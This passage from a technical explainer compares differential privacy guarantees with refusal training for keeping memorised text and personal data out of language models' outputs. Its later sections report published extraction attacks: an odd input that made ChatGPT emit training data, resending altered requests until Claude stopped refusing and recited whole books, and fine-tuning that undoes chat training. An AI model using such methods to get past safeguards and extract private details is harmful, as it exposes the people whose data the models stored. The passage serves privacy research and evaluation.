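At an epsilon of 2 and a negligible delta, a test that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can find at most about 7.4% of members, compared with 1% for random guessing. At an epsilon of 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the same formula gives a meaningless limit of nearly 3,000%. Applying the definition in the other direction lowers the limit only to 99.97%.

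An epsilon of 8 still gives some protection. A membership test that flags at most one non-member in a million can identify at most 0.3% of members. If a secret is hard to guess, an attacker's chance of guessing it stays very small even after increasing by a factor of 2,981, the most this epsilon allows.

Say the newsletter also printed the club's nine-digit account number by mistake, and the bank had picked the number at random. A model trained without the newsletter knows nothing about it, so any method of getting a guess from that model succeeds one time in a billion. With the newsletter in the data, the chance is at most

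e^ε / 1,000,000,000 + δ.

At an epsilon of 2 and a negligible delta, this is about 1 in 135 million. At an epsilon of 8, it is about 1 in 335,000. Neither figure depends on how sophisticated the method is.

A delta of 1 in 100,000 raises the cap at an epsilon of 2 from 1 in 135 million to 1 in 100,000, and almost all of the new cap comes from delta. The original 2006 paper by Dwork and McSherry's group illustrates what such a delta could permit with a procedure that picks one record at random and publishes it in full. With n records, adding or removing any one of them changes the probabilities by only about 1/n, so a delta of that size would allow the procedure even though it always exposes someone. For a training set of a billion records, a delta of 1 in 100,000 would allow about 10,000 of them to be published. Abadi and colleagues therefore prefer a delta below one over the number of records.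 For a secret with a billion possible values, delta must be well below one in a billion for epsilon to determine the cap.

Repeated questions don't weaken the protection of a differentially private model as they do that of a model that has only learned to refuse. The privacy proof covers the weights, so epsilon stays the same however many questions an attacker asks. More guesses still improve the attacker's chances, as they would without the model. If a list of a million candidate account numbers has a 0.1% chance of including the right one without the model, using a model with an epsilon of 2 to draw up the list raises that chance to at most 0.74%.

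### What later training can change

The guarantee also survives further training because of a property called post-processing. Let f be anything someone does to the finished model, such as sampling from it, storing it at lower precision, training it to refuse or attacking it. For any set of results, consider the set of models that f turns into those results. The definition already limits the probability of that set of models, so the same limit applies to the results. If f is random, the same reasoning applies to each possible outcome of its randomness. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) states the condition that the later computation must not depend on the protected data.

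DP-SGD relies on this property. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) explains that once noise has been added to the gradient, applying that gradient to the model needs no further protection. *DP-OPD* (2026) describes a method in which a large, privately trained model generates synthetic text. A smaller model then learns from that text and the large model's outputs, with no noise added to its training. The smaller model keeps the guarantee because its training never uses the original records.

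A privacy reward can break the differential privacy guarantee by using protected data again. A developer might pretrain a model with differential privacy and then penalise any answer that contains Tilda Varnham's phone number. The scorer needs the number to recognise it, so the later training uses the protected record. Penalising only the true number makes it stand out as too improbable, so the penalty could put into the weights the number that private pretraining had kept out. A reward that discourages all phone numbers, without using a list of real ones, would keep the guarantee.

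Refusal training does not give a proven epsilon to a model that had none. A model trained without the newsletter has about a one-in-ten-million chance of ranking Varnham's number as the most probable of the ten million seven-digit numbers, while a model that has memorised the number almost always ranks it first. With a negligible delta, e^ε must therefore be at least about ten million, which requires an epsilon of at least 16. In the ideal case, refusal training penalises every number without changing which one ranks first, so epsilon is still at least 16 afterwards. It could be far higher, since this is only one way of telling the models apart and nobody has proved an upper limit.

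Later training can reduce epsilon in principle. Setting every weight to zero would reduce it to zero, because both training runs would then end in the same useless model. But a developer who wants to claim a smaller epsilon has to prove that the later training brings the two runs close together, and a high score on sampled answers doesn't prove that.

A developer can run the later training with DP-SGD, but the resulting epsilon covers only the examples used at that stage, so the newsletter in the pretraining data gains no protection. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) tried this on human preferences between answers, at an epsilon of 16. The trained model favoured the preferred answer in 55% of test pairs, compared with 64% without the noise, and training took six times as long.

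### Guarantees that act on answers

Differential privacy began as protection for answers, so protection need not act on the weights. In the original scheme, the server leaves its database unchanged and adds noise to each reply in proportion to how much one entry could change that reply. If somebody asks how many of a club's members owe money, one entry can change the count by at most 1, so noise of typical size 1/ε is enough.

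The server may also refuse a question that would give one entry too much influence over the answer. Anyone can tell from the question alone whether the server will refuse it, so the refusal reveals nothing about the entries. The selective refusals that RULE trains, however, reveal who is on the list.

Private prediction applies the same idea to machine learning. The model stays on the developer's machines, and only noisy answers leave them. One well-known design is PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), which *DP-SGD vs PATE* (2021) compares with private training of the weights. The developer divides the records into separate groups and trains one model, called a teacher, on each group. The teachers vote on the answer to each question, and the software adds noise to the vote counts and returns the answer with the highest noisy count.

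If there are 250 teachers and the newsletter is in the data of just one, leaving it out can change at most one vote, moving it from one answer to another. Noise of typical size 20 then gives an epsilon of 0.1 for the question. If 210 teachers agree on the next word of a sentence and 40 prefer another, the majority almost always wins despite the noise. When the question is the next digit of Varnham's number, 249 teachers scatter their votes over the ten digits, giving each about 25, and the noise hides the single vote that the one teacher that has memorised the number adds to the right digit.

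This is a real guarantee about outputs, so output-level protection can be more than suppression. PATE and a privacy reward both change what users see while memorised text stays in some model's weights. But PATE limits the newsletter's influence to one vote and adds enough noise to mask it. A learned reward falls short because it sets no limit on how far one record can shift the answer probabilities. A developer could set such a limit either at the output or in training.

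Private prediction consults the protected data for every answer, so repeated questions weaken the guarantee. If every token counts as one question at an epsilon of 0.1, a 100-token answer has a total epsilon of 10 under simple addition. Better accounting reduces the total, but it still grows with use. PATE avoids this by having the teachers answer a limited set of public questions and training a new model, the student, on the noisy results. Because of post-processing, people can then question the student as often as they like, and even see its weights, without weakening the guarantee. The teachers' weights are not safe to publish, because anyone who steals the teacher trained on the phone number can extract it. A developer who serves the teachers' votes directly therefore has a guarantee only against people limited to asking questions.

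### What counts as one record

A stated epsilon means little without a definition of "one record." For example, Google pretrained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, from scratch with DP-SGD. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in nine billion, where one record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

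The software splits long documents across several sequences and packs short ones together, so a sequence is not equivalent to a document or a person. It can also sample the same document up to seven times, though for most sources it usually does so fewer than three times. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate record.

In their announcement of the model, also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model therefore essentially does not know a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, though it will generally be able to provide a fact that many sequences contain.

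Between these two cases, the protection weakens quickly. This is the property that the textbook chapter by Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, *Differential Privacy* (2024), and others call group privacy. To compare a dataset that contains five copies of a secret with one that contains none, delete the copies one at a time. Each deletion can change a probability by a factor of e^ε, so five records at an epsilon of 2 have a joint epsilon of 10. Delta grows as well, in this case by a factor of about 3,400. With VaultGemma's figures, the limits for the nine-digit account number are:

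| Sequences containing the number | Joint epsilon | Highest possible chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | about 1 in 133 million |
| 5 | 10 | about 1 in 45,000 |
| 7 | 14 | about 1 in 820 |
| 10 | 20 | about 49% |
| 11 | 22 | no limit |

These are worst cases that the proof does not rule out, and the real chances are probably much lower. But the guarantee is weakest for repeated text, which a model is also most likely to memorise, so deleting duplicates before training is a useful addition to DP-SGD.

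Sinha and McKenna recommend a larger unit, all of one user's data, where a developer can tell which data belongs to whom. That is feasible for messages typed on a phone but much harder on the web, where it may also protect the wrong person. Varnham did not write the newsletter. If the editor printed her number and another member posted it on a forum, grouping the data by author would put her number in two other people's records. Hannah Brown and colleagues made a broader form of this objection in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022), arguing that private information in ordinary language has no clear borders because people repeat it and whether sharing it is acceptable depends on the context.

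### VaultGemma and the cost of private pretraining

The standard deviation of VaultGemma's noise is only 0.61 times the clipping limit, so a sequence's contribution to a training step can be larger than the noise. The protection comes largely from randomly selecting the sequences for each step. Training took 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences in each, from a dataset of 13 trillion tokens. If those tokens fill about 12.7 billion sequences, each sequence entered only about four steps, and an outsider does not know which. On the same estimate, delta is slightly above one over the number of sequences, so it only roughly meets the rule of thumb that it should be below that value. However, delta in DP-SGD covers unlucky draws in which the probability ratio exceeds the limit, often by a small amount, rather than the publication of random records.

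The developers also tested VaultGemma for memorisation. They gave it 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and checked whether it produced the next 50. It reproduced none of these continuations, even approximately, while every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy reproduced some. The proof also covers secrets too short for this test, such as a phone number.

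Training with differential privacy produces a much weaker model. The technical report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3, a newer Google model of the same size, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
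| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna describe this performance as the level of non-private models from about five years earlier, but on HellaSwag it is below that level. Gemma 3 had a different training recipe, so privacy may not account for the whole gap.

The largest loss in the table is in general knowledge, as expected, since many facts appear in few documents. DP-SGD doesn't distinguish between a treasurer's phone number and the boiling point of an obscure compound, and it limits how well the model learns either one if it is rare.

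In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues found that a differentially private model tends to make false statements about facts it has not learned. They gave models the titles of Wikipedia articles, had them write the articles, and used another model to check each claim against the original. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 with one billion parameters. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although the articles did not exist when it was trained. On articles about AI, VaultGemma scored 43.2% and GPT-2 scored 27.7%. Gemma 2, which had the same training data as VaultGemma but twice the parameters, scored about as well as Gemma 3 on both sets of articles.

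To test how often a fact must appear before a model learns it, Ramesh and colleagues trained the small version of GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of made-up places, over 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At an epsilon of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass. At an epsilon of 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. These thresholds would not carry over to pretraining on trillions of tokens, where far larger batches reduce the effect of the noise, and VaultGemma did learn some facts at an epsilon of 2. But the experiment shows that differential privacy treats a fact that appears once the same way it treats a secret that appears once.

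The loss may also affect some groups more than others. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) warns that DP-SGD can amplify existing biases. A dialect or disease that appears in few records contributes little to each batch, so the noise can obscure it too.

More computing power recovers some of the lost quality. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) works out how model size, batch size, data and epsilon trade off. Its main advice is to train a much smaller model on much larger batches than one would without differential privacy, because the same noise matters less when it is spread over more records. Raising epsilon brings diminishing returns unless the developer also adds data or computing power. VaultGemma's final training error came within 1% of the scaling-law forecast.

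VaultGemma was the largest open model pretrained entirely with differential privacy when it came out, and no larger one seems to have followed. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) still used it as the privately pretrained model in its comparisons.

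## Extracting text by prompting a model trained to refuse

Unlike a differentially private model, a model trained to refuse has no proven limit on what questions can reveal, so the only way to test its refusals is to try to get past them. Refusal training should work best against people who can only send prompts and read the answers.

### Why ChatGPT looked private

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. They did not have OpenAI's training data, so they merged four public collections of text into a nine-terabyte stand-in and looked for runs of 50 tokens that appeared in both the stand-in and the model's output. With ordinary prompts, 0.02% of the 50 million tokens the model wrote belonged to such a run. The rate was at least 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation. By this measure, ChatGPT leaked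 less than any other model in the study.

Then the researchers found an unusual input that made the model drop its conversational style and emit training data about 150 times as often. They suspect the input worked like the marker that separates documents in pretraining, so the model started a new document instead of continuing a chat. For $200 in queries, they extracted more than 10,000 different memorised passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information, such as phone numbers and addresses, and found that 16.9% contained some that also appeared in the stand-in data.

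The low rate had misled observers because the usual test relies on a model continuing a document from its training data, which a chat model rarely does. The formatting around each message marks the end of the user's turn, so the model begins a reply. Post-training has also taught it to decline some requests. When the model replies or refuses instead of continuing the document, the test detects no memorisation, even if the text is in its weights.

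Nasr and colleagues demonstrated this with the 1,000 longest passages they had just extracted. They gave the chat model all but the last 50 tokens of each passage and asked for the rest. It completed 3.5% of them exactly, although it had already produced all of them in response to the unusual input. The instruct version completed 75%. OpenAI had probably given the two models different post-training, so the passages must have come from pretraining, and the chat training had left most of them in the model.

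The input worked on this model but on no other production model the researchers tried, so the result is weak evidence about how much other chatbots leak. Still, people could make the same mistake with any chat model they test only with ordinary prompts.

### Whole books from production models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. If the reply roughly matched the original, they kept asking for more without supplying any more of the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent each of them randomly altered versions of the request until it complied.

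A model that writes tens of thousands of words about a boy wizard will reproduce some phrases from *Harry Potter* by chance. The researchers therefore counted only long matches. Their software finds runs of identical words that occur in the same order in the book and the output. It joins runs that are no more than two words apart and discards any result shorter than 20 words. Then it joins what is left across gaps of up to ten words, and discards anything shorter than 100. The score is

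near-verbatim recall = identical words in the surviving blocks / words in the book.

The words in the gaps earn nothing. In one passage of *Frankenstein*, six fragments merged into a single block of 141 matching words.

This is a strict test. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the usual minimum as 50 tokens, about 37 words, and warns that shorter matches may be stock phrases or may reuse words from the prompt. Cooper, who is also an author of the book study, was criticising *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) for counting five-word matches. Cooper argues that the best check is to run the same procedure on text the model cannot have seen. Ahmed and colleagues did this with a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models got past the opening.

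These results are for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost covers only the repeated requests to continue, though the altered requests were also cheap.

| Model | Altered requests needed | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
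| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude's safeguards blocked 257 altered requests but failed on the 258th, and the model then reproduced nearly the whole book. It also reproduced nearly all of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. A refusal that works more than 99% of the time can therefore protect very little if an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

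GPT-4.1 did much better, but its 4.0% reflects its refusals more than its memory. The model stopped at the end of the first chapter. When the researchers restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more of the text, though they also had to supply more of it, because each chapter needed its own opening sentence. GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later granted the identical one.

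Most of the runs recovered 10% of a book or less, even though the researchers mainly chose books that another model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorised heavily. They also tuned the settings separately for each model, partly to avoid the services' output filters, and warn against using the results to rank the models. The companies don't publish enough about their post-training for outsiders to know whether any of the four models had a reward aimed specifically at recitation. The study tests refusal training as the companies deployed it, which may be weaker or stronger than a design such as RULE.

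### How rarely open models leak

The best evidence about refusal training comes from open models, where researchers can compare a chat model with the pretrained model it came from. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) collected 500 outputs per attack from each of several Llama models. They measured the share of outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens found in public pretraining data. None of the attacks used knowledge of the model's training data.

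The table shows this share for Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, before and after chat training.

| Type of prompt | Pretrained model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Short snippets of Wikipedia | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| Random tokens | 10.8% | 1.2% |
| Tokens chosen to make the model as uncertain as possible | 22.2% | 1.2% |

Chat training cut the success rate of the strongest attack by a factor of about 18. The unusual input from 2023 never worked on any of the three chat models tested. Prompt-only methods from earlier research succeeded in at most 0.2% of outputs.

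Ko and colleagues report higher figures of 2.8% to 6.0% for their own combined method and 1.4% for an earlier attack by Nasr and colleagues. Both methods train the model further before prompting it, which requires more access than an ordinary user has. Such a user could not match even the 1.2% in the last row, because the researchers needed the model's weights to choose the tokens and entered those tokens without the usual chat formatting.

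Chat training does protect against people who try to extract any memorised text they can, but it is hard to tell how much from 500 outputs. Even if none of them contains a match, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6% (the 95% upper confidence bound). At a rate of just 0.2%, 100,000 outputs would include about 200 with memorised text, though many of those might repeat the same well-known passages.

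These results differ from the book study's because Ko and colleagues were looking for any memorised text, without knowing what to ask for. Ahmed and colleagues wanted particular books, picked ones that were likely to be memorised, and knew how each began. Somebody who wants Tilda Varnham's phone number also knows what to ask for, but the number is less likely to have been memorised than a book as famous as Harry Potter.

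### Books and phone numbers

Novels are arguably a poor stand-in for personal data. A bestseller appears in the training data many times, in whole copies and in quotations, and each recovered page gives the model more context for the next one. The treasurer's number appeared in one newsletter and, at seven digits, is far too short to meet the 100-word minimum for detection.

The objection is mostly about whether the model stored the text, though, and the attacker also needs to get past the refusals. The chance of success per try is roughly

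chance of getting past the refusal × chance that the model then gives the right number.

Suppose one altered request in 258 gets past the refusal, as happened with Claude, and the model then gives Varnham's number 48% of the time, as in the earlier example of a memorised number. An attacker would need about 370 requests for an even chance of getting it. If the model had never stored the number and could only guess, the attacker would need about 1.8 billion. The book study provides evidence about how often altered requests get past the refusal, but almost none about how often the model would then give a private person's number. A company may also train its models to refuse requests for phone numbers more reliably than requests for text from novels.

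The 2023 results are more relevant because the text extracted from ChatGPT included real people's contact details. They show that personal data can remain in a model after chat training, and that someone can extract it using only prompts. The researchers got personal information about dozens of people but didn't choose whose, so the results don't show that they could have extracted a specific person's details.

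### Remembering or guessing

A second objection is that some apparent leaks are only good guesses. If a model receives the name Tilda Varnham and produces an email address with her first name, a dot and her surname at a popular provider, it may not have memorised the address.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much of the answer the prompt gives away:

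overlap = length of the longest string shared by prompt and answer / length of the answer.

Suppose the newsletter lists a fax number, 555-0148, just before the treasurer's phone number, 555-0147. A prompt containing the fax number already includes the first six of the phone number's seven digits, so the overlap is 6/7, or about 0.86, and a correct answer is weak evidence of memorisation. If the prompt contains only Varnham's name, the overlap with her phone number is zero, and a correct answer is strong evidence.

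The researchers applied this measure to multilingual models with up to 13 billion parameters, in 32 languages. When given the 100 tokens that came before an email address or phone number in its training data, the largest model produced 1.08% of the addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The average overlap was 0.90 for the addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. In cases with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate was almost zero for both addresses and phone numbers. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number or extension that differed by a digit or two.

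Prompts that gave only a name worked even less well, producing the right email address at most 0.06% of the time. About 80% of these correct addresses were Gmail addresses, usually close to the person's name. The models could also produce addresses that were not in their training data when the name contained enough information. The few phone numbers they got right were all in Russian, and the email address in the prompt always contained the number's digits.

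These results are a good reason to distrust leak counts that ignore the prompt. They are weaker evidence that models don't memorise personal data, because an answer can be both easy to guess and memorised, and the control excludes such cases without showing whether the model guessed or remembered. When the researchers asked the largest model for lists of contact details without naming anyone, about 0.3% of its output was real, which amounted to 140 email addresses and 2,074 phone numbers from the training data. Luo and colleagues consider this negligible, since many of the entries were generic and the output did not reliably link them to a person.

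Other pretrained models have reproduced more personal information. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) gave Pythia-6.9b the text that preceded 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in its training data. The model reproduced 13.6% of them exactly, though some of the preceding text may have revealed the answer. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) avoids that problem by using blank email headers, which contain no names. In 5,000 attempts, GPT-J-6B produced an average of 374 different addresses that appear in the emails from the energy company Enron in its training data. A few could be chance combinations of a common name and Enron's domain, but most probably aren't.

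These three studies are evidence of how much stored personal information refusals have to protect, but none tested whether refusals hold. For most people whose details appear once or twice in the training data, the model may well have stored nothing. A privacy reward matters for the minority whose details it did store, and people can't tell from a low average memorization rate whether they are in that minority.

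### When the training prompts contain the data

Refusal training can also expose data that pretraining did not. The prompts used in reward training to elicit protected data will usually mention the person concerned or quote the text. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu et al., 2025) found that models can reproduce their post-training data, including reinforcement learning prompts.

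One extraction method uses the formatting that marks the turns of a conversation. This formatting usually appears only in post-training, so a model prompted with the formatting and no message tends to produce text resembling a post-training example. Researchers sampled 100,000 outputs this way from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics questions. Some of the outputs contained training questions word for word.

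Reinforcement learning made many of the training questions more probable than they were under the pretrained model, in some cases raising the probability from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. At the higher probability, an attacker would need to sample about 69,000 outputs for an even chance of seeing a given question, compared with 69 billion before.

This is surprising, because reinforcement learning rewards only the answer. The formula for the weight changes uses the probability of the answer given the prompt, so training never directly makes the prompt more probable. Barbero and colleagues don't know what causes the increase. One possibility is that answers often restate the question, so rewarding them also makes the question's wording more probable.

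They also looked at examples from supervised training, where a model learns to copy written answers. They counted near-copies with the same meaning, and estimated that a character-by-character comparison would miss at least 90% of them. Counting near-copies makes sense for a maths question whose wrong options have changed, but not for a phone number.

Nobody seems to have tried to extract training prompts from a model trained with a privacy reward, but the risk depends on what those prompts contain. If they are questions such as "What is Tilda Varnham's phone number?", extracting one reveals that somebody wanted her number protected, but not the number itself. Kassem's dissimilarity reward is riskier because its prompts are 50-token passages from the original training data. If the number is in one of those passages, training meant to hide it presents it to the model again, possibly many times.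 A developer can avoid this by leaving protected details out of the prompts and giving them only to the scorer, which compares them with the model's answers. Names are harder to leave out because the model has to learn whom to protect.

The method works only when the user controls the formatting, as anyone who has the model's weights does. Commercial chat services add the formatting themselves, which makes the attack harder. However, Barbero and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that users may be able to imitate that formatting.

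## Recovering suppressed text by further training

Someone who can only send prompts has to work with the model's existing probabilities. Further training can change those probabilities, so it can bring out text that almost no prompt would. It is also the strongest test of suppression, because if a model reproduces a passage after training on data that doesn't contain it, the passage must already have been in the weights.

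### What unrelated training can supply

Tilda Varnham's phone number carries about 23 bits of information, which training examples unrelated to Varnham cannot supply. But those examples can teach the model a much simpler tendency to answer questions about phone numbers with a phone number. If the right digits are still in the weights, that tendency may be enough to make the model output them.

In the earlier worked example, a penalty of 1 on every number cut the true number's probability from 30% to about 2.7 in 100,000, but left it 300 times as probable as each wrong number. Suppose somebody trains that model again with the opposite reward, 1 point for any answer that gives a phone number, whether right or wrong, and keeps the same drift penalty. In the ideal case the two rewards cancel:

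π₀(y) · exp(−1/β) · exp(+1/β) = π₀(y).

The true number's probability returns to 30%, and the designer of the second reward did not need to know the number. A model that was never trained on the newsletter would also give out phone numbers after the same training, but only about one in ten million would be Varnham's.

Recovering text through further training is evidence that the model retained it only if neither the new training data nor the questions that follow contain the text. RULE's relearning test does not meet this condition. A failed recovery is weaker evidence than a successful one, because training on other data might have recovered the text.

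### How much survives reinforcement learning

Memorised text can survive reinforcement learning even when nobody tries to recover it. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (*Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. They first trained a 1.8-billion-parameter Gemini model on synthetic Python programs. It memorised 319 of them, not counting programs that a control model could complete without having seen them. They then applied reinforcement learning with a reward for good code suggestions, which had nothing to do with privacy.

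Between 43% and 47% of the 319 programs remained memorised, although the paper's abstract calls this a majority. A separate test used file paths containing invented people's names, which the model reproduced in 54.8% of cases before reinforcement learning. The rate stayed the same with a strong drift penalty, but fell to 46.8% with a weaker penalty and to 12.6% with the weakest. A developer who lets the model drift further can therefore suppress more, as expected from the calculation above. The study didn't test whether further training could recover the suppressed text.

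One result from Pappu and colleagues favours output rewards, because it suggests that little of a reward model's training data passes into the model it scores. When they used the programs only to train the reward model and as prompts, the final model memorised 0.9% of them, compared with 17.6% when it trained on them directly. For the file paths, the figures were 0% and 50%.

### Undoing chat training through a paid service

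*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando et al., 2025), the conference version of the 2023 ChatGPT study, added an attack based on further training. The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 continue documents again, as a pretrained model does. They used two training sets, one of 1,000 ordinary documents from a public collection and the other of 1,000 memorised passages they had already extracted from ChatGPT.

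They then gave each model 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia to continue. The table shows the share of output tokens that belonged to a run of at least 50 tokens found in their collection of web text. Text from the new training examples did not count.

| Model | Original chat model | After ordinary documents | After extracted passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.8% | 11.35% |
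| Llama 2 Chat, 70 billion parameters | 0.0% | 0.12% | 1.44% |

The training cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4. It also let the researchers try to extract particular texts. They gave the retrained GPT-3.5 the openings of passages that ChatGPT was known to have memorised but that were not in the new training data, and it produced the next 50 tokens exactly in over 75% of cases.

Further training recovered much less from Llama 2. The pretrained version scored 4.11% on the same test, and even the better training set restored only about a third of that rate. Nasr and colleagues suggest that the model may hold more memorised text that is hard to extract. Chat training may also have erased some of it, and this experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

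The attack recovered very little personal data. The retrained models produced phone numbers or email addresses only after training on the extracted passages, and then only four from GPT-3.5 and two from GPT-4. With the unusual prompt that had worked on ChatGPT, 9.5% of outputs contained at least one phone number or email address. A large rise in memorised text therefore doesn't imply a similar rise in leaked contact details.

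### Novels recovered from plot summaries

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (March 2026), the largest experiment of this kind, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. The researchers trained each model to expand a summary of a scene into a full passage in the author's style, a task that a company selling writing software might choose. They then gave each model summaries of scenes from books that were not in the new training data.

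For 30 of the books, the new training data consisted of other books by the same author. For the other 51, it consisted only of novels by Haruki Murakami, who wrote none of the 51. The models wrote 100 passages for each scene, and the researchers compared all of them with the book:

coverage = words of the book inside a matching run of at least five words / all words of the book.

The coverage figures exclude matches that also appeared in the summary. The ordinary GPT-4o covered 7.36% of a book on average, and its longest matching run was 26 words. After further training, the three models covered an average of 35.24% of the books in the same-author group and 48.54% of those in the Murakami group. The highest scores for single books were around 85% to 90%. The Murakami group's average is probably higher because it has more bestsellers, and popular books tended to have higher coverage. Training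 on randomly chosen authors instead of Murakami gave almost the same results.

Cooper criticises the measure for accepting five-word matches and also points out that a single match counts everywhere the phrase occurs in the book. The models write about 100 times as much text as the book contains, which gives them many opportunities to match common phrases by chance. The summaries also follow the original sentence by sentence, so they may reveal some of its wording.

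The paper's detailed results support much of this criticism. These are the figures for GPT-4o after training on Murakami:

| Book | Coverage before | Coverage after | Longest run after, in words | Separate runs of more than 20 words after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 7.9% | 91.9% | 394 | 249 |
| *Twilight* | 9.9% | 85.9% | 462 | 899 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 9.8% | 79.2% | 467 | 485 |
| *The Love Hypothesis* | 5.2% | 43.0% | 17 | 0 |
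| *Human Acts* | 6.3% | 25.4% | 15 | 0 |

The model covered 43% of *The Love Hypothesis* but never produced more than 17 consecutive words of it, so that much coverage does not prove memorisation. Across the Murakami group, about 77% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Counting only those long runs would reduce average coverage from 48.54% to roughly 3%.

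The researchers tried to measure how much coverage arises by chance. Two unrelated books covered 0.9% of each other on average, and passages written for one book covered 11.1% of an unrelated one. The ordinary GPT-4o scored 7.36%, which is below 11.1% and so is no sign of memorisation. But the chance level is probably above 11.1% for a model that has a summary of the right book, because the summary supplies names and events. A fairer control would use novels published after the models' training data ended.

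The headline coverage figures are inflated, but the recovery is real for the most heavily memorised books. A model does not write 394 consecutive words of *Coraline* by luck, and a summary half as long as the passage cannot contain them. About 40% of GPT-4o's runs of more than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the one summarised, so the summary is unlikely to have supplied their wording. Cooper accepts that the long runs are genuine reproduction and that further training can reveal text a model memorised earlier.

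### Why synthetic stories unlocked little

The researchers used two other training sets to test, on *The Handmaid's Tale*, whether any training on the summary task would have the same effect simply by breaking the model's habit of avoiding quotation. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain, recovered about as much of the book as training on Murakami's novels did. Training on 5,736 short stories written by a language model raised coverage only slightly and produced almost no long runs.

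The task was the same in both cases, so learning to expand summaries is not enough to recover the text. The researchers argue that training on text from the pretraining data restores the model's access to other text it learned during pretraining. Woolf's novels were almost certainly in that data, they say, and the synthetic stories were not. This is plausible, but the synthetic stories also differ from Woolf in style and quality, and the test covers only one book. A stronger control would use new, human-written literary fiction that no model had seen.

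None of the new training data contained *The Handmaid's Tale*, but after training on Murakami, GPT-4o produced a run of 425 words from the novel, compared with 18 before.

### One model before and after chat training

Meta has published the weights of both the pretrained and the chat version of Llama 3.1 405B, so the *Whack-a-Mole* researchers could follow the same books through three stages:

| Stage | Coverage of the tested books |
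|---|---|
| Pretrained model | up to 92.0% |
| Chat model | 10.5–24.5% |
| Chat model after training on Murakami | 49.7–80.3% |

The pretrained model's longest run was 2,680 words. Chat training reduced coverage to a level that a model with no memory of the books might reach, so a tester who saw only the chat model could easily have concluded that it didn't contain them. Further training restored much of the lost coverage. The same happened with two French novels, although the new training data was all in English.

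Coverage stayed below the pretrained model's peak. The model may have lost some of the text, or training on Murakami's novels may have recovered only part of what it retained.

This is the clearest published case of suppression followed by recovery, but ordinary chat training suppressed the books, with no reward aimed specifically at memorised text. The studies that introduced RULE, PURGE and the dissimilarity reward include no comparable sequence of stages. A purpose-built reward might suppress text more durably, which could be tested by repeating these three stages with it.

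### Rewarding correct answers to trivia

Novels are long and widely copied, and the researchers who recovered them were looking for memorised text. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) tested a case closer to accidental recovery. They trained three chat models to answer 1,052 factual questions, mostly about obscure subjects, using GRPO, the same algorithm as RULE and PURGE, with no drift penalty. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong one and 0 for an empty one.

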